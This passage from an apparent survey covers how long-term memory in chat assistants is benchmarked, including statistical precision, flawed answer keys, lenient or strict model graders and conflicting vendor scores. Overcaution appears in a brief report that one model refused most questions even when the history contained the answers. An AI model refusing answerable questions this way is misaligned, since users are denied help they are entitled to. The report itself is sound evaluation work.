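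Tavakoli and colleagues report that models perform substantially worse as conversations get longer, though unevenly. With the full history, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.24 out of 1 on the shortest conversations, 0.28 at 500,000 tokens, 0.26 at a million and 0.10 at 10 million. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.24, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.11 at the same lengths. Both fell sharply at 10 million tokens, where none of the tested models could read the whole conversation. The researchers gave each model the latest part that fit, so GPT-4.1-nano, with a window of a million tokens, received only the last tenth of the text. The low scores at that length mainly show the effect of discarding most of the history.

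On BEAM, retrieval often did better than giving the model the whole conversation, even at the shortest length, which seems to contradict ConvoMem. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.32 with five retrieved exchanges and 0.24 with the whole conversation. Most of that difference came from questions whose answers weren't in the conversation. The model scored 0.80 on these with retrieval and 0.20 with the full text, perhaps because a long conversation contains more material for a plausible wrong answer. On questions about a stated detail, the model did better with the full text, scoring 0.51 against 0.39 with retrieval. Which approach scores higher therefore depends partly on how many unanswerable questions a benchmark includes.

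All four models in this test are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Researchers still use BEAM, and *SelfMem* (2026) describes tests of a newer memory system on it with GPT-5.4-nano, at lengths up to a million tokens. In those tests, earlier questions and the model's answers stay in the prompt for later questions, so an early mistake could affect later answers. Tavakoli and colleagues instead added each question separately to the original conversation, so scores from the two setups are not directly comparable.

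DynamicMem measures how performance changes as one user's history grows, which a single long history can't show. Xie and colleagues tested five memory systems every three months, each time on all the app logs up to that date. GPT-5-mini had to fill in the user's current profile, for example by describing their exercise routine, and then use such facts in practical tasks.

Between 3 and 15 months, profile scores fell for all five systems, by 4.4 points for plain retrieval and 16.7 for SimpleMem, which merges related memories into summaries. Most of the decline came from preferences, which users never stated outright, so systems had to infer them from scattered actions. Scores for habits fell less in three of the five systems, because each repetition of a habit added evidence.

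One simulated user preferred to learn from detailed technical papers and webinars, but only one email showed this. SimpleMem retrieved the email in the first three tests. By the fourth, a growing number of records about workshops and cooking had pushed it out of the results, and in the fifth the system described the user as someone who liked hands-on learning. SimpleMem still stored the email but could no longer retrieve it, whereas Spencer's budgeted notes lost old facts because they were deleted.

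Merging also made it harder for memory systems to register changes. A-Mem, which revises its existing notes, scored 89% on preferences that had just changed at 6 months, but only 39% at 15 months. HippoRAG2, which adds new entries beside the old ones, had a smaller drop, from 88% to 63%.

Scores on the practical tasks, however, rose slightly for four of the five systems as the history grew, which Xie and colleagues attribute to later records that repeat the relevant facts. In these tasks, the systems were weakest on habits. They scored 52 to 57% when asked to describe a habit but only 5 to 10% when they had to raise it themselves, for instance by reminding a user of the weekly budget review on a Sunday morning.

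The researchers also had GPT-5.4 classify a sample of the failures. In more than 93% of them, the evidence from the memory system was irrelevant, incomplete or ambiguous, so a better answering model would have helped little. DynamicMem has only ten users and no conversations, so it is better suited to comparing ways of storing information than to predicting how well a chat assistant would perform.

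### Why long tests are expensive

Testing a finished product can be harder than testing a model, because researchers may have to use it as a customer would. In August 2024, ChatGPT and Coze offered memory only through their websites, so Wu and colleagues had five annotators enter the conversations by hand, one message at a time. The annotators then opened a new session, asked the question, graded the answer and cleared the product's memory before starting again.

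The annotators covered 97 questions this way, with histories of only 3 to 6 sessions. Using LongMemEval's standard histories would have meant entering about 4,700 sessions for each version of each product. The annotators also skipped questions that depended on session dates, because they couldn't keep using a changing product for months. The test had no questions about missing information.

On these short histories, GPT-4o got 91.8% right when it received the whole history as text. ChatGPT with the same model got 57.7%, and Coze got 33.0%. ChatGPT did better with the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 71.1%. Even a short history can therefore reveal a poor memory system when the product doesn't let the model reread earlier sessions. The test could not show how either product would perform after 50 sessions, when it would have rewritten its notes many more times.

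Software can enter the histories so that nobody has to type them, but processing them is still expensive. Each of the 500 questions in LongMemEval S has its own history, so one run of the full-history baseline requires about 58 million input tokens. On LongMemEval M, it would require about 750 million, if the model could accept histories that long.

Long histories are also difficult to check. In a pilot for DynamicMem, verifying that one user's events were consistent took more than five hours, because a reviewer may have to compare every event with every other. Xie and colleagues gave most of this work to a model and passed only the doubtful cases to people. For BEAM, two annotators rated how realistic the conversations were after reading the first 25 turns, 25 from the middle, 25 near the end and some at random in between. The longest conversations, which average 7,757 turns, received the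 highest rating for realism, 4.8 out of 5, although the annotators had read only a small fraction of them.

### Elapsed time without more text

Months can pass without adding any text to the history. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of elapsed time by keeping the stored records the same and changing only the date the user returns. In one example, a user books a health check for May 6, and the assistant keeps notes about fasting and documents. The user later asks how to plan the evening. If it is May 5, the assistant should help them prepare for the check. By June 5, the appointment has passed, and the records don't show whether the user went.

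Su and colleagues collected 940 answers from five models, covering up to 19 kinds of event, such as visa interviews and driving tests. Most of the follow-up questions came one day before the event, or 30 or 120 days after it. The model always received the same four records from the earlier conversation, so wrong answers couldn't be due to failing to store or find the appointment.

In the basic version, the user's message didn't give the date, but the model could check a clock. After the event had passed, the four models with visible reasoning checked it in 105 of 112 cases. Of the 92 answers that the grader could classify, 42 still treated the event as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made this mistake in none of its 21 answers, while the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24.

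The models' reasoning usually noted that the date had passed. Across three versions of the test, 116 of 346 answers correctly noted this in their reasoning but still gave advice that treated the event as upcoming. The error was no less common after a longer absence. In the basic version, it appeared in 34 of 55 answers after 30 days and 35 of 55 after 120. When the software supplied the clock reading automatically, errors rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120.

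Putting the current date in the user's message cut the errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of answers. Telling the model that the event date had passed cut them from 73 to none in 123 pairs. But the model then risked assuming that the user had attended, when they might have missed or postponed the event. A word search found language associated with a completed event in 102 of 189 such answers. The search also counted cautious phrases, so fewer than 102 answers assumed that the user had attended.

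The test may exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use. Su and colleagues wrote all the material themselves, in Chinese, and the records included an old plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day, which is easy to reuse by mistake when the question is about tonight. Still, the study shows that four short records can produce an update failure, and a benchmark could miss this failure no matter how many sessions it added. LongMemEval attaches a date to every question, so the model does not have to look it up, and none of its questions tests what the assistant does about an appointment whose outcome nobody recorded.

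## How many users and questions a benchmark needs

Long histories take a lot of work to write and a lot of compute to run, so designers often create a few of them and ask many questions about each. LoCoMo, for example, has 1,540 standard questions on ten conversations. Questions about the same history are not independent, because how a system does on some of them helps predict how it will do on the rest. The score is therefore less precise than a score on 1,540 independent questions would be.

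Questions about the same user share causes of failure. If a memory system stores the wrong date for a user's house move, it can get every question that depends on the move wrong. If a user writes vaguely or has three friends with similar names, most questions about that user become harder. Questions about someone else aren't affected by that user's quirks.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few towns. They measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language-model data:

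design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per history. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between histories. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every question counts in full. If ρ is 1, a system gets all of a history's questions right or all of them wrong, so each history is worth only one question. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

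LoCoMo averages 154 questions per conversation. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 153 × 0.05 = 8.65, and the 1,540 questions would be equivalent to about 178 independent ones. For a system that answers 80% correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). That is about 2 points for n = 1,540 but about 6 points for n = 178.

Adding questions about the same ten conversations would hardly help. With ρ at 0.05, the effective number of questions could never exceed 10/ρ, or 200. Removing questions also does little harm. To save money, *DYCP* (2026) tested 50 questions per conversation instead of nearly 200. At the same ρ, that reduces the effective number only from about 183 to 145.

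### How large the correlation is

The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption, and measurements on LoCoMo suggest it is too high. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) compares a system that condenses conversations into facts with one that searches the original text. The comparison used all 1,985 LoCoMo questions, including the adversarial ones that most researchers leave out. Across the ten conversations, accuracy ranged from 56.4 to 73.2% for the first system and from 55.2 to 71.1% for the second. Much of that spread is chance, because accuracy measured on about 200 questions per conversation varies randomly by several points. The published figures imply a ρ of about 0.006 for the first system and 0.002 for the second, with design effects of about 2.2 and 1.3.

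At a ρ of 0.006, the margin in the LoCoMo example would be about 3 points, not 6. But ten conversations are too few to measure ρ well. A rough 95% interval for the first system extends up to 0.03, and a ρ that high would give the standard LoCoMo questions a design effect of more than 5.

In other tests, clustering matters much more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that it made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks each math question in ten languages. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. Translations of one question are more alike than questions about different parts of someone's life, so *DMV-Bench* (2026) is a closer comparison. It tests agents' memory for images, using chains of questions that share the same stored memories. In the most extreme case, accounting for this clustering widened a 95% interval from 35.2–36.4% to 31.3–39.4%.

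Researchers don't have to guess ρ for their own results. Miller's guidance is to calculate a clustered standard error, which for a benchmark of user histories is

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²)

where s_ic is the score on question i about history c, and s̄ is the average score. The inner sum adds up how far a history's questions lie above or below the average. If they tend to miss in the same direction, the sum is large and so is the error. Miller also recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) includes this correction, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models.

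The correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb that about 50 are needed. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8 to 12% of the time. LoCoMo has ten clusters, and a common adjustment for so few replaces the 1.96 in the margin formula with 2.26, which would raise the 6-point margin to nearly 7.

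### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and for that purpose some of the error cancels out. The expected score of system A on history c can be written as

μ_A + h_c + g_(A,c)

where μ_A is the system's average, h_c is how easy the history is for any system, and g_(A,c) is how well it suits system A in particular. If system B answers the same questions, h_c disappears when one score is subtracted from the other.

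In the comparison by Edogun and colleagues, the condensing system led by 2.0 points over all 1,985 questions. The standard error of this lead is about 1.5 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples. Comparing the systems question by question reduces it to 1.1, and allowing for the clustering of questions within ten conversations raises it only to about 1.3. The lead could still be due to chance, though not mainly because of the clustering.

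Matching the questions doesn't remove g, the part that depends on both the user and the system. The condensing system was 9.5 points ahead on one conversation and 3.1 behind on another. Clustering can also still matter in matched comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. After accounting for clustering by subject, five or six of the nine comparisons between models next to each other in the ranking would have needed more questions than the test contains.

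Even a matched comparison on LoCoMo covers only ten pairs of invented friends, so it can't show whether the better system would also be better for a programmer who pastes in code or for someone who writes in two languages. Some studies have even fewer users. In *LSREP* (2026), one person wrote all the conversations, and the paper acknowledges that its error margins don't apply to other users. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that one memory system improved the main score by 9.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 15.6. But the calculation resampled the questions for each of four users and kept the users fixed, so the interval applies only to those four.

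### Six questions or six users

A benchmark can be large overall and still have tiny subgroups, which is a criticism Pakhomov and colleagues make of LongMemEval. Its 30 preference questions have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and some subgroups of six questions have a margin of about 40. These figures come from the usual formula for 95% confidence, assuming 50% accuracy. For six questions, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) is 0.40. Pakhomov and colleagues' own benchmark, ConvoMem, is far larger but still has one group of 16 questions, with a margin of about 24 points.

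With only six questions, the formula is unreliable. If a system gets all six right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although an exact calculation shows that the system's true accuracy could be as low as 54%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Testing few users also limits how strong the evidence can be, as Spencer's study of the ranking that reversed over nine weeks shows. The graph store gained 37 points on the budgeted notes for one user and none for another. Spencer used an exact test to check whether the average gain could be chance. If there were no real effect, each of the six users' results would be equally likely to favor either system, giving 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. The strongest possible result is all six favoring the same system. A two-sided test also counts the mirror image,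 so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, can't fall below 2/64 = 0.031.

With the second grader's marks, the p-value was 0.031, the lowest possible with six users. With the original grader's marks, one user showed no change and the p-value was 4/64 = 0.063, above the conventional limit of 0.05. More questions per user could make each user's result more reliable but couldn't lower the minimum p-value. Spencer also resampled the six users and got a 95% interval of 8.3 to 26.2 points for the original grader's result. This interval excludes zero even though the exact test was inconclusive, but such intervals can be too narrow with so few users.

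### Five users or 360

EngramaBench and HorizonBench take opposite approaches. EngramaBench has five invented people, who are a professor, a startup founder, a musician, a product lead and a doctoral student. Each has 20 conversations and 30 questions. At this size, a researcher can read the whole benchmark and examine every mistake. It is also cheap to run. Answering all 150 questions with GPT-4o cost $3.33 when the model reread the full history and $0.67 when it used Engrama, the graph-based memory system that the paper tests.

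The full history scored higher overall, 0.62 out of 1 compared with 0.54 for Engrama. Engrama scored higher only on questions that combine different areas of a person's life, with 0.653 compared with 0.629. There are only 30 such questions, so the difference is less than one correct answer. With five users, the exact test described above can't give a p-value below 2/32 = 0.063.

HorizonBench has 4,245 questions spread across 346 of its 360 simulated users, or about 12 for each of those 346. With ρ at 0.05, they would count as about 2,700 independent questions, compared with 61 for EngramaBench. That is enough to detect small effects. Li and colleagues found that models were on average 2.7 points less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.2 points from resampling the users.

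The computation required is correspondingly higher. At about 163,000 tokens per history, one model processes roughly 690 million tokens to answer every question once. The interval covers only variation among users from this generator, and adding another thousand of them would not make the sample more like real people.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team can afford 100 million input tokens to test a model that rereads the full history for every question. The number of tokens it needs is

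users × questions per user × tokens per history × runs

The table shows four ways to spend the budget, assuming 80% accuracy and a ρ of 0.05.

| Priority | Users | Questions per user | Tokens per history | Runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More users | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| More questions per user | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6.0 points |
| Longer histories | 10 | 10 | 1 million | 1 | 9.4 points |
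| Repeated runs | 20 | 10 | 100,000 | 5 | up to 6.7 points |

Spreading the same number of questions over more users makes the score more precise, but how much depends on ρ. At the 0.006 implied by Edogun's results, 100 users with ten questions each would give a margin of 2.5 points, and ten users with 100 questions each would give 3.1. With a difference that small, the team might prefer ten histories that it can check carefully.

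A memory system has to process each history only once. Edogun's condensing system then read an average of 963 tokens of stored material per question. Each extra question therefore adds very little processing, while each new user adds another full history. This gives designers a reason to build benchmarks like LoCoMo, with few users and many questions.

Repeated runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from a system answering the same question differently from one run to the next. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports two runs of one system on LongMemEval, with 479 and 475 correct answers out of 500. Eight questions changed between right and wrong. At that rate, unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by only about a tenth. However, both runs used the same retrieved passages, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the system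 rebuilt its memory.

Repeated runs are still useful for judging small leads. *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a state-of-the-art LoCoMo score of 89.22% with GPT-4.1-mini. Another system using the same model, *HyMem* (2026), scored 89.55, 88.50 and 87.86% in three runs. Even if both teams' test conditions were identical, which system ranked higher could depend on which run HyMem's developers reported. Edogun and colleagues repeated one comparison a week later and saw accuracy shift by 4 points, so they advise against trusting smaller differences between separate runs.

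Grading also adds to the cost. Spencer's study initially used about 15,000 model calls for grading and 12,700 for answering. Adding more baselines and having a second model regrade everything took another 18,721 calls.

A team can't always choose the design with the smallest margin of error, because some failures appear only in long histories. A test with a hundred three-week histories would have measured the early lead of Spencer's budgeted notes very precisely but missed the later reversal. As a compromise, a team can test the same users at several dates, as Spencer did. Comparing each user's results across those dates measures the effect of a longer history without the team having to write a separate set of users for each length.

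## Questions, answer keys and grading

Testing more users narrows the margin of error around a score, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer key or a careless grader. One LongMemEval question, which asks how long the user's daily commute is, shows where such errors can enter. The key gives 45 minutes each way. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) tried the question on several setups. One searched the history with a small embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. It found an unrelated remark about commuting and answered "an hour each way". With a better embedding model, the same code found the right passage. Given the whole history, GPT-4o-mini answered "45 minutes", but Claude Sonnet replied that it didn't have that information.

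A wrong answer can come from the search or from the answering model, and a grader can mark a right answer wrong. In *LazyMem* (2026), human checkers found that a model grader had rejected "45 minutes" because the answer key was "45 minutes each way".

### What each type of question reveals

LongMemEval has six types of question, and each exposes different weaknesses. Wang ran all 500 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

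| Question type | Questions | Search, small embedding model | Search, better embedding model | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the user stated | 70 | 75.7% | 87.1% | 70.0% |
| Something the assistant said | 56 | 89.3% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| User's preference | 30 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Several sessions | 133 | 24.1% | 35.3% | 36.8% |
| Dates and times | 133 | 30.1% | 40.6% | 34.6% |
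| Updated fact | 78 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 71.8% |

Questions about a single fact mainly test the search, because one passage contains the answer. Questions that span several sessions also test whether the system kept every piece of the answer. When Wang had the model keep its own notes, limited to 4,096 tokens, the model answered 58.6% of the single-fact questions correctly but only 3.3% of those that spanned several sessions.

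If a fact has been updated, the search may return both the old and the new value, and the model has to recognize which is current. When Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped sorting retrieved passages by date in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, accuracy on update questions fell by 7.7 points, with no significant loss on any other question type. Questions about time can reveal errors made during storage. In one *LazyMem* failure, a message sent on October 4 referred to something that happened "yesterday", and the software stored the event under October 4 instead of October 3.

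Unanswerable questions test whether an assistant makes things up. LongMemEval has 30 of them, which Wu and colleagues made by adding false premises to existing questions. A high score on these means little by itself, since an assistant that always refused would get them all right. For example, Claude Sonnet refused 63% of the questions Wang asked it with the full history, although the history contained the answers.

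LoCoMo's adversarial questions, 22% of the total, are unanswerable too, and scoring them has led to errors. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports a bug in how the LoCoMo code distributed by Mem0 grades refusals. AutoMem, which develops another memory system, withdrew a score in this category that it called a "fake 100%". The score was 95.74% with a model grader switched on.

### Errors in the answer key

*We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) checked the answers to the 1,540 standard questions and found 99 errors that affect scores, or 6.4%. In one case, the key identifies a car as a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a picture captioned as a red sports car. The model name appears in a search string used to find the stock photo, and memory systems never receive that string. In another, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the key gives the Sunday.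 For 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

The auditors have a commercial interest, because Penfield works on its own memory project and many rival products advertise LoCoMo scores. But they published every error they found, so anyone can check them, and *LazyMem* reports a similar error rate. Its annotators found 19 wrong answers in the key, or about 6%, while reviewing grades on 314 LoCoMo questions.

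Other answers are debatable rather than wrong. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects that some LoCoMo questions test reasoning more than memory, such as one whose answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". LongMemEval has errors too. *DolphinBench* (2026) cites GitHub users' reports of arithmetic mistakes and mislabeled evidence, but gives no overall error rate.

The effect of a flawed key depends on how high the scores are. If a fraction e of the key is wrong, a system's score is

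score = (1 − e) × p + e × c

where p is its accuracy on the sound questions and c is the share of the flawed questions on which it gets credit. For LoCoMo, e is 99/1,540, or 0.064. A system that answers every question correctly, and gets no credit where the key is wrong, scores 93.6%.

Two vendors claim scores of 92.5% and 94.7% for their systems. The first score means that about 1,425 answers were marked right. If none of those were on flawed questions, the system's accuracy on the 1,441 sound questions is 98.9%. If it got credit on all 99 flawed questions, its accuracy on the sound ones is 92.0%. The same calculation for the second system gives a range of 94.3 to 100%. The ranges overlap, so the lower-scoring system could be the more accurate one. The second system leads by 34 questions, about a third of the number with wrong keys, and sampling error adds to the uncertainty.

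This is the worst case. If both systems answer truthfully, both are marked wrong on the flawed questions, so their order stays the same and the gap between them shrinks slightly. The errors can shift the difference between two systems by at most 6.4 points, so they can't reverse a large lead, such as 80% over 60%.

A system can score above 93.6% only if it gets credit for answers that the conversation doesn't support or the grader passes answers that differ from the key. A score of 96.1%, which two vendors claim, requires this on at least 39 of the flawed questions.

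Researchers can correct errors in the answer key, but their scores are then no longer comparable with older ones. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 90.91% on LoCoMo after regrading every answer against the original conversation, and notes that this is not a standard leaderboard result.

### How graders go wrong

The simplest way to mark an answer is to count the words it shares with the key, but this penalizes good answers that use different words. In an example from *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), the question is how many doctor's appointments someone had in March, and the key is "2". A correct reply that named both doctors scored 7.7 out of 100 for word overlap. Most researchers therefore use a model to grade answers.

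The grader's instructions strongly affect the result. Under a common LoCoMo prompt, which *ERSkill* (2026) reproduces, the grader should be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic". In the prompt's example, the question is what someone got on their last trip to Hawaii, and the key is "A shell necklace". A reply like "You brought back a souvenir from Hawaii" could pass. Under the prompt in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), the grader should instead reject answers that are too vague to be equivalent to the key.

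Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade them with the settings and prompts that published evaluations use. GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.81% of the wrong answers. It rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers, which contained none of the details the question asked for. A memory system with poor retrieval might give such vague answers when it finds the right conversation but misses the fact.

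Graders appear much more reliable in other tests. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given separate instructions for each type of question, agreed with human experts on more than 97% of LongMemEval answers. On LoCoMo, *EverMemOS* (2026) reports about 98% agreement between people and GPT-4o-mini, though on only 25 answers, and *REMem* (2026) reports 93% on 100 answers.

Both results can be true because they come from different sets of answers. The agreement figures are based on real systems' answers, most of which are clearly right or clearly wrong, while Penfield Labs tested the grader only on wrong answers. Suppose that of a system's 100 answers, 85 are right, 12 contain a specific error and 3 are vague. At Penfield's error rates, the grader would wrongly accept about 1.3 of the specific errors and 1.9 of the vague answers. If it also accepted all the right answers, it would agree with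 a human on about 97 of the 100.

But the agreement rate wouldn't reveal a bias toward systems that give vague answers. If all 15 of a system's wrong answers were vague, the grader would accept about 9 of them, and the system would score 94% instead of 85%. A system that said it didn't know in those 15 cases would score 85%. Penfield Labs conclude that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted. That goes too far, because 63% is the rate at which the grader accepted deliberately wrong answers, not a margin of error on a score. Their test does show that an agreement rate from ordinary answers doesn't rule out a large error for a particular system.

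Graders can also be too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded 12 methods on LoCoMo with the benchmark's original grading prompt, and the *LazyMem* annotators checked every grade. Its grades differed from theirs on 294 of 3,768 answers, and in 293 of these cases it had marked a right answer wrong. Correcting the grades raised the methods' scores by 4 to 11 points and changed some of the rankings. On LongMemEval, the same grader's grades matched the annotators' 97.4% of the time, and its errors were split almost evenly between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones.

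Replacing the grader doesn't always change the results much. *EvalMem* (2026) regraded seven systems' LoCoMo answers with a second model, and the average score moved by at most 0.6 points without changing the ranking. Some apparent grading errors are software failures. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), a zero can mean a wrong answer, a badly formatted verdict or a failed request, and the saved records don't show which.

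### Questions that need no memory

A correct answer is evidence of memory only if the model couldn't have produced it without the history. If a question is about a real company or a published paper, the model may know the answer from its training, a problem researchers call leakage. *DolphinBench* points out that every system then gets the question right whether or not its memory works.

The best-known figure comes from *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 on one part of the benchmark using only what they had learned in training. That part tests research agents, which must connect facts from several academic papers and Wikipedia pages, so the figure doesn't apply to chats about a user's life. Models can answer far fewer questions without the history when the conversations are about invented people. In Wang's test, GPT-4o-mini answered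 2.2% of LongMemEval's questions correctly without any history. The rate was highest, at 14.3%, for questions about something the assistant had said, probably because an assistant's earlier advice is often general knowledge that the model can produce again.

Xu and colleagues' main remedy is to replace the entities with invented ones. A model lists the people, organizations, methods, numbers and years in each item and makes up substitutes. A program then inserts the substitutes everywhere, including in the questions, answers and source documents, so that the facts stay consistent. With this change, scores without memory dropped to near zero.

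Invented names don't prevent a model from guessing, so designers also give a model each question without the history and remove those it still gets right. For questions about code, Xu and colleagues check separately whether the intended memory is enough to answer, whether unrelated material misleads the model, and whether the wording gives the answer away. A verifier with only one check had a false-positive rate of 62%. The results of these tests depend on which model is used, and a later model may know or guess more.

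### Competing scores from vendors

Companies that sell memory systems advertise their LoCoMo scores, but these scores are often not comparable. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists 92.5% for Mem0 and the 94.7% that Zep claims for itself. But ByteRover, another vendor, measured 75.1% for Zep and 66.9% for Mem0. ByteRover has also published two scores for its own system, 92.2% and 96.1%.

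Mem0 attributes most such differences to the grader, the answering model and whether the system reorders search results before answering. It says its own score was low probably because ByteRover tested an older version. That would explain most of the gap, since Mem0 reported 71.4% for its previous version, but it leaves 4.5 points for other differences. In *LazyMem*, Mem0's open-source software, with an open model answering, got 45% on the 314 LoCoMo questions, or 56% after human correction. The name "Mem0" on a leaderboard can therefore refer to systems with very different scores.

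Some reported scores measure whether a system retrieves the evidence for an answer, not whether it answers correctly. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) reports that a memory system called MemPalace reached 100% on LoCoMo by retrieving 50 items per question, in effect the entire conversation. With ten items, it found 60.3% of the evidence, or 88.9% when a model reordered the results.

Scores on BEAM vary just as much. In *Long-term memory API for AI agents*, past.dev claims first place with 90.65% at a million tokens and 85.03% at 10 million, and lists Mem0 at 64.1% and 48.6%. It acknowledges that each vendor ran its own test, so the ranking isn't a controlled comparison.

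A BEAM score means little without details such as the answering model and grader. In tests by Liu and colleagues at the shortest length, their simple retrieval system, BRIDGE, scored 0.370 out of 1 with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, compared with 0.345 for LIGHT, the memory system from the original BEAM paper. past.dev claims 92.08% at that length. The gap is too large to attribute to memory without knowing how the systems would score with the same answering model and grader.

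Even BRIDGE's lead over LIGHT depends on one of BEAM's ten categories, event ordering. Without that category, LIGHT leads by 0.375 to 0.360. The original paper scored event ordering with a different metric, on which correct answers get only about 0.7.

### Rankings that change with the test setup

The choice of grading prompt can change systems' rankings as well as their scores. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded six memory systems' LoCoMo answers with three prompts, each taken from the developers of one of the systems. The top two systems changed places depending on the prompt, while the other four kept theirs. With the prompt from Nemori's developers, Nemori led MAGMA by 0.781 to 0.741. With the prompt from MAGMA's developers, MAGMA led by 0.670 to 0.602. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom also developed MAGMA, consider the rankings robust, and for large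 differences they are. When two systems score closely, however, a vendor could claim first place by choosing the prompt.

The answering model can matter more. Wang compared retrieval with the full-history baseline on LongMemEval, using three models:

| Answering model | Questions | Retrieval | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
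| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% |

A researcher would recommend rereading the full history after testing only Gemini, but retrieval after testing only Claude. The smaller set of questions doesn't explain Gemini's result, because GPT-4o-mini again did about equally well with retrieval (61.4%) and the full history (60.2%) on 88 of the same 100 questions. Most of Claude's losses came from refusals. A shorter history of about 47,000 tokens raised its score to 38%, but retrieval reached 61% on those questions. These models are old, and newer ones may handle long histories better, but different designs could still score best for different models on the same test.

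A ranking can stay the same when the answering model is weaker. Nemori stayed ahead of SimpleMem when Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, although Nemori's score fell from 0.781 to 0.447 and SimpleMem's from 0.289 to 0.102. The smaller model also made more formatting errors when updating the memory, so the scores reflect both how it stored information and how it answered.

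Liu and colleagues controlled for the answering model when they compared BRIDGE with published results. On LongMemEval, BRIDGE was only 1.4 points behind EmergenceMem, a more complex system, which is within the margin of error. On EverMemBench, it beat the best published memory system by about 6 points with each of two answering models. They conclude that these benchmarks can't distinguish between memory designs, though their own tests of whether an assistant applies a remembered rule in its work did. The prompts and the amount of retrieved text still differed between systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory design.

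Wang's comparison with Mem0 shows how much the choice of embedding model can matter. On 88 questions, Mem0 scored 72.7%, while plain search scored 61.4% with the small embedding model and 73.9% with the better one. Preparing a single history took Mem0 about two hours and more than 1,000 model calls, while plain search took about a minute and no model calls.

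## Facts and preferences that change

In LongMemEval's update questions, the user has stated the new fact somewhere in the history, so a system that finds the latest relevant passage can answer. Over months, people's lives also change in ways they never state. Someone who mentions breaking a leg doesn't usually add that they have stopped cycling to work, so everything they have said about their commute is now out of date.

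A stored fact can go out of use in four ways. The user might say outright that a doctor has ruled out the nut allergy from March, and the assistant then has to replace the old fact. They might only imply the change, for instance by asking how to store the peanut butter they now eat every morning, and the assistant has to infer it. A fact can also expire without any further message, as a four-week elimination diet does. Su and colleagues tested this kind of change with appointments that had passed. Finally, the user might ask the assistant to forget the allergy. The allergy may still be real, but the assistant should no longer use it or bring it up.

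### Corrections and requests to forget

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated corrections with requests to forget. It uses 403 generated short conversations in which a user introduces, corrects or withdraws facts, with 2,006 questions about them. Models answered each question twice, once with only the short conversation and once with its parts scattered through unrelated chats in a history of about 61,000 tokens. In a typical forgetting scenario, the user shares a temporary credential and later asks the assistant to delete it but keep another fact. The assistant can fail by revealing the credential or by losing the other fact.

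The seven models that read the whole long history rarely gave the old value after a correction (1.6 to 3.9% of cases), but they revealed values they had been asked to forget in 11.6 to 26.8% of cases. A correction gives the model a new value to use, whereas after a request to forget, the old value is still in the text and the model has to withhold it. The forgetting rates may overstate the risk, because some questions ask what the user wanted removed, which invites the model to repeat it. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model they used as a grader was somewhat unstable.

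Questions about corrections were harder when the model saw only search results. GPT-4.1-mini answered 82.1% of them correctly when the search returned whole sessions, but 51.9% when it returned single messages. A message such as "sorry, it's 19104" is of little use without the message it corrects.

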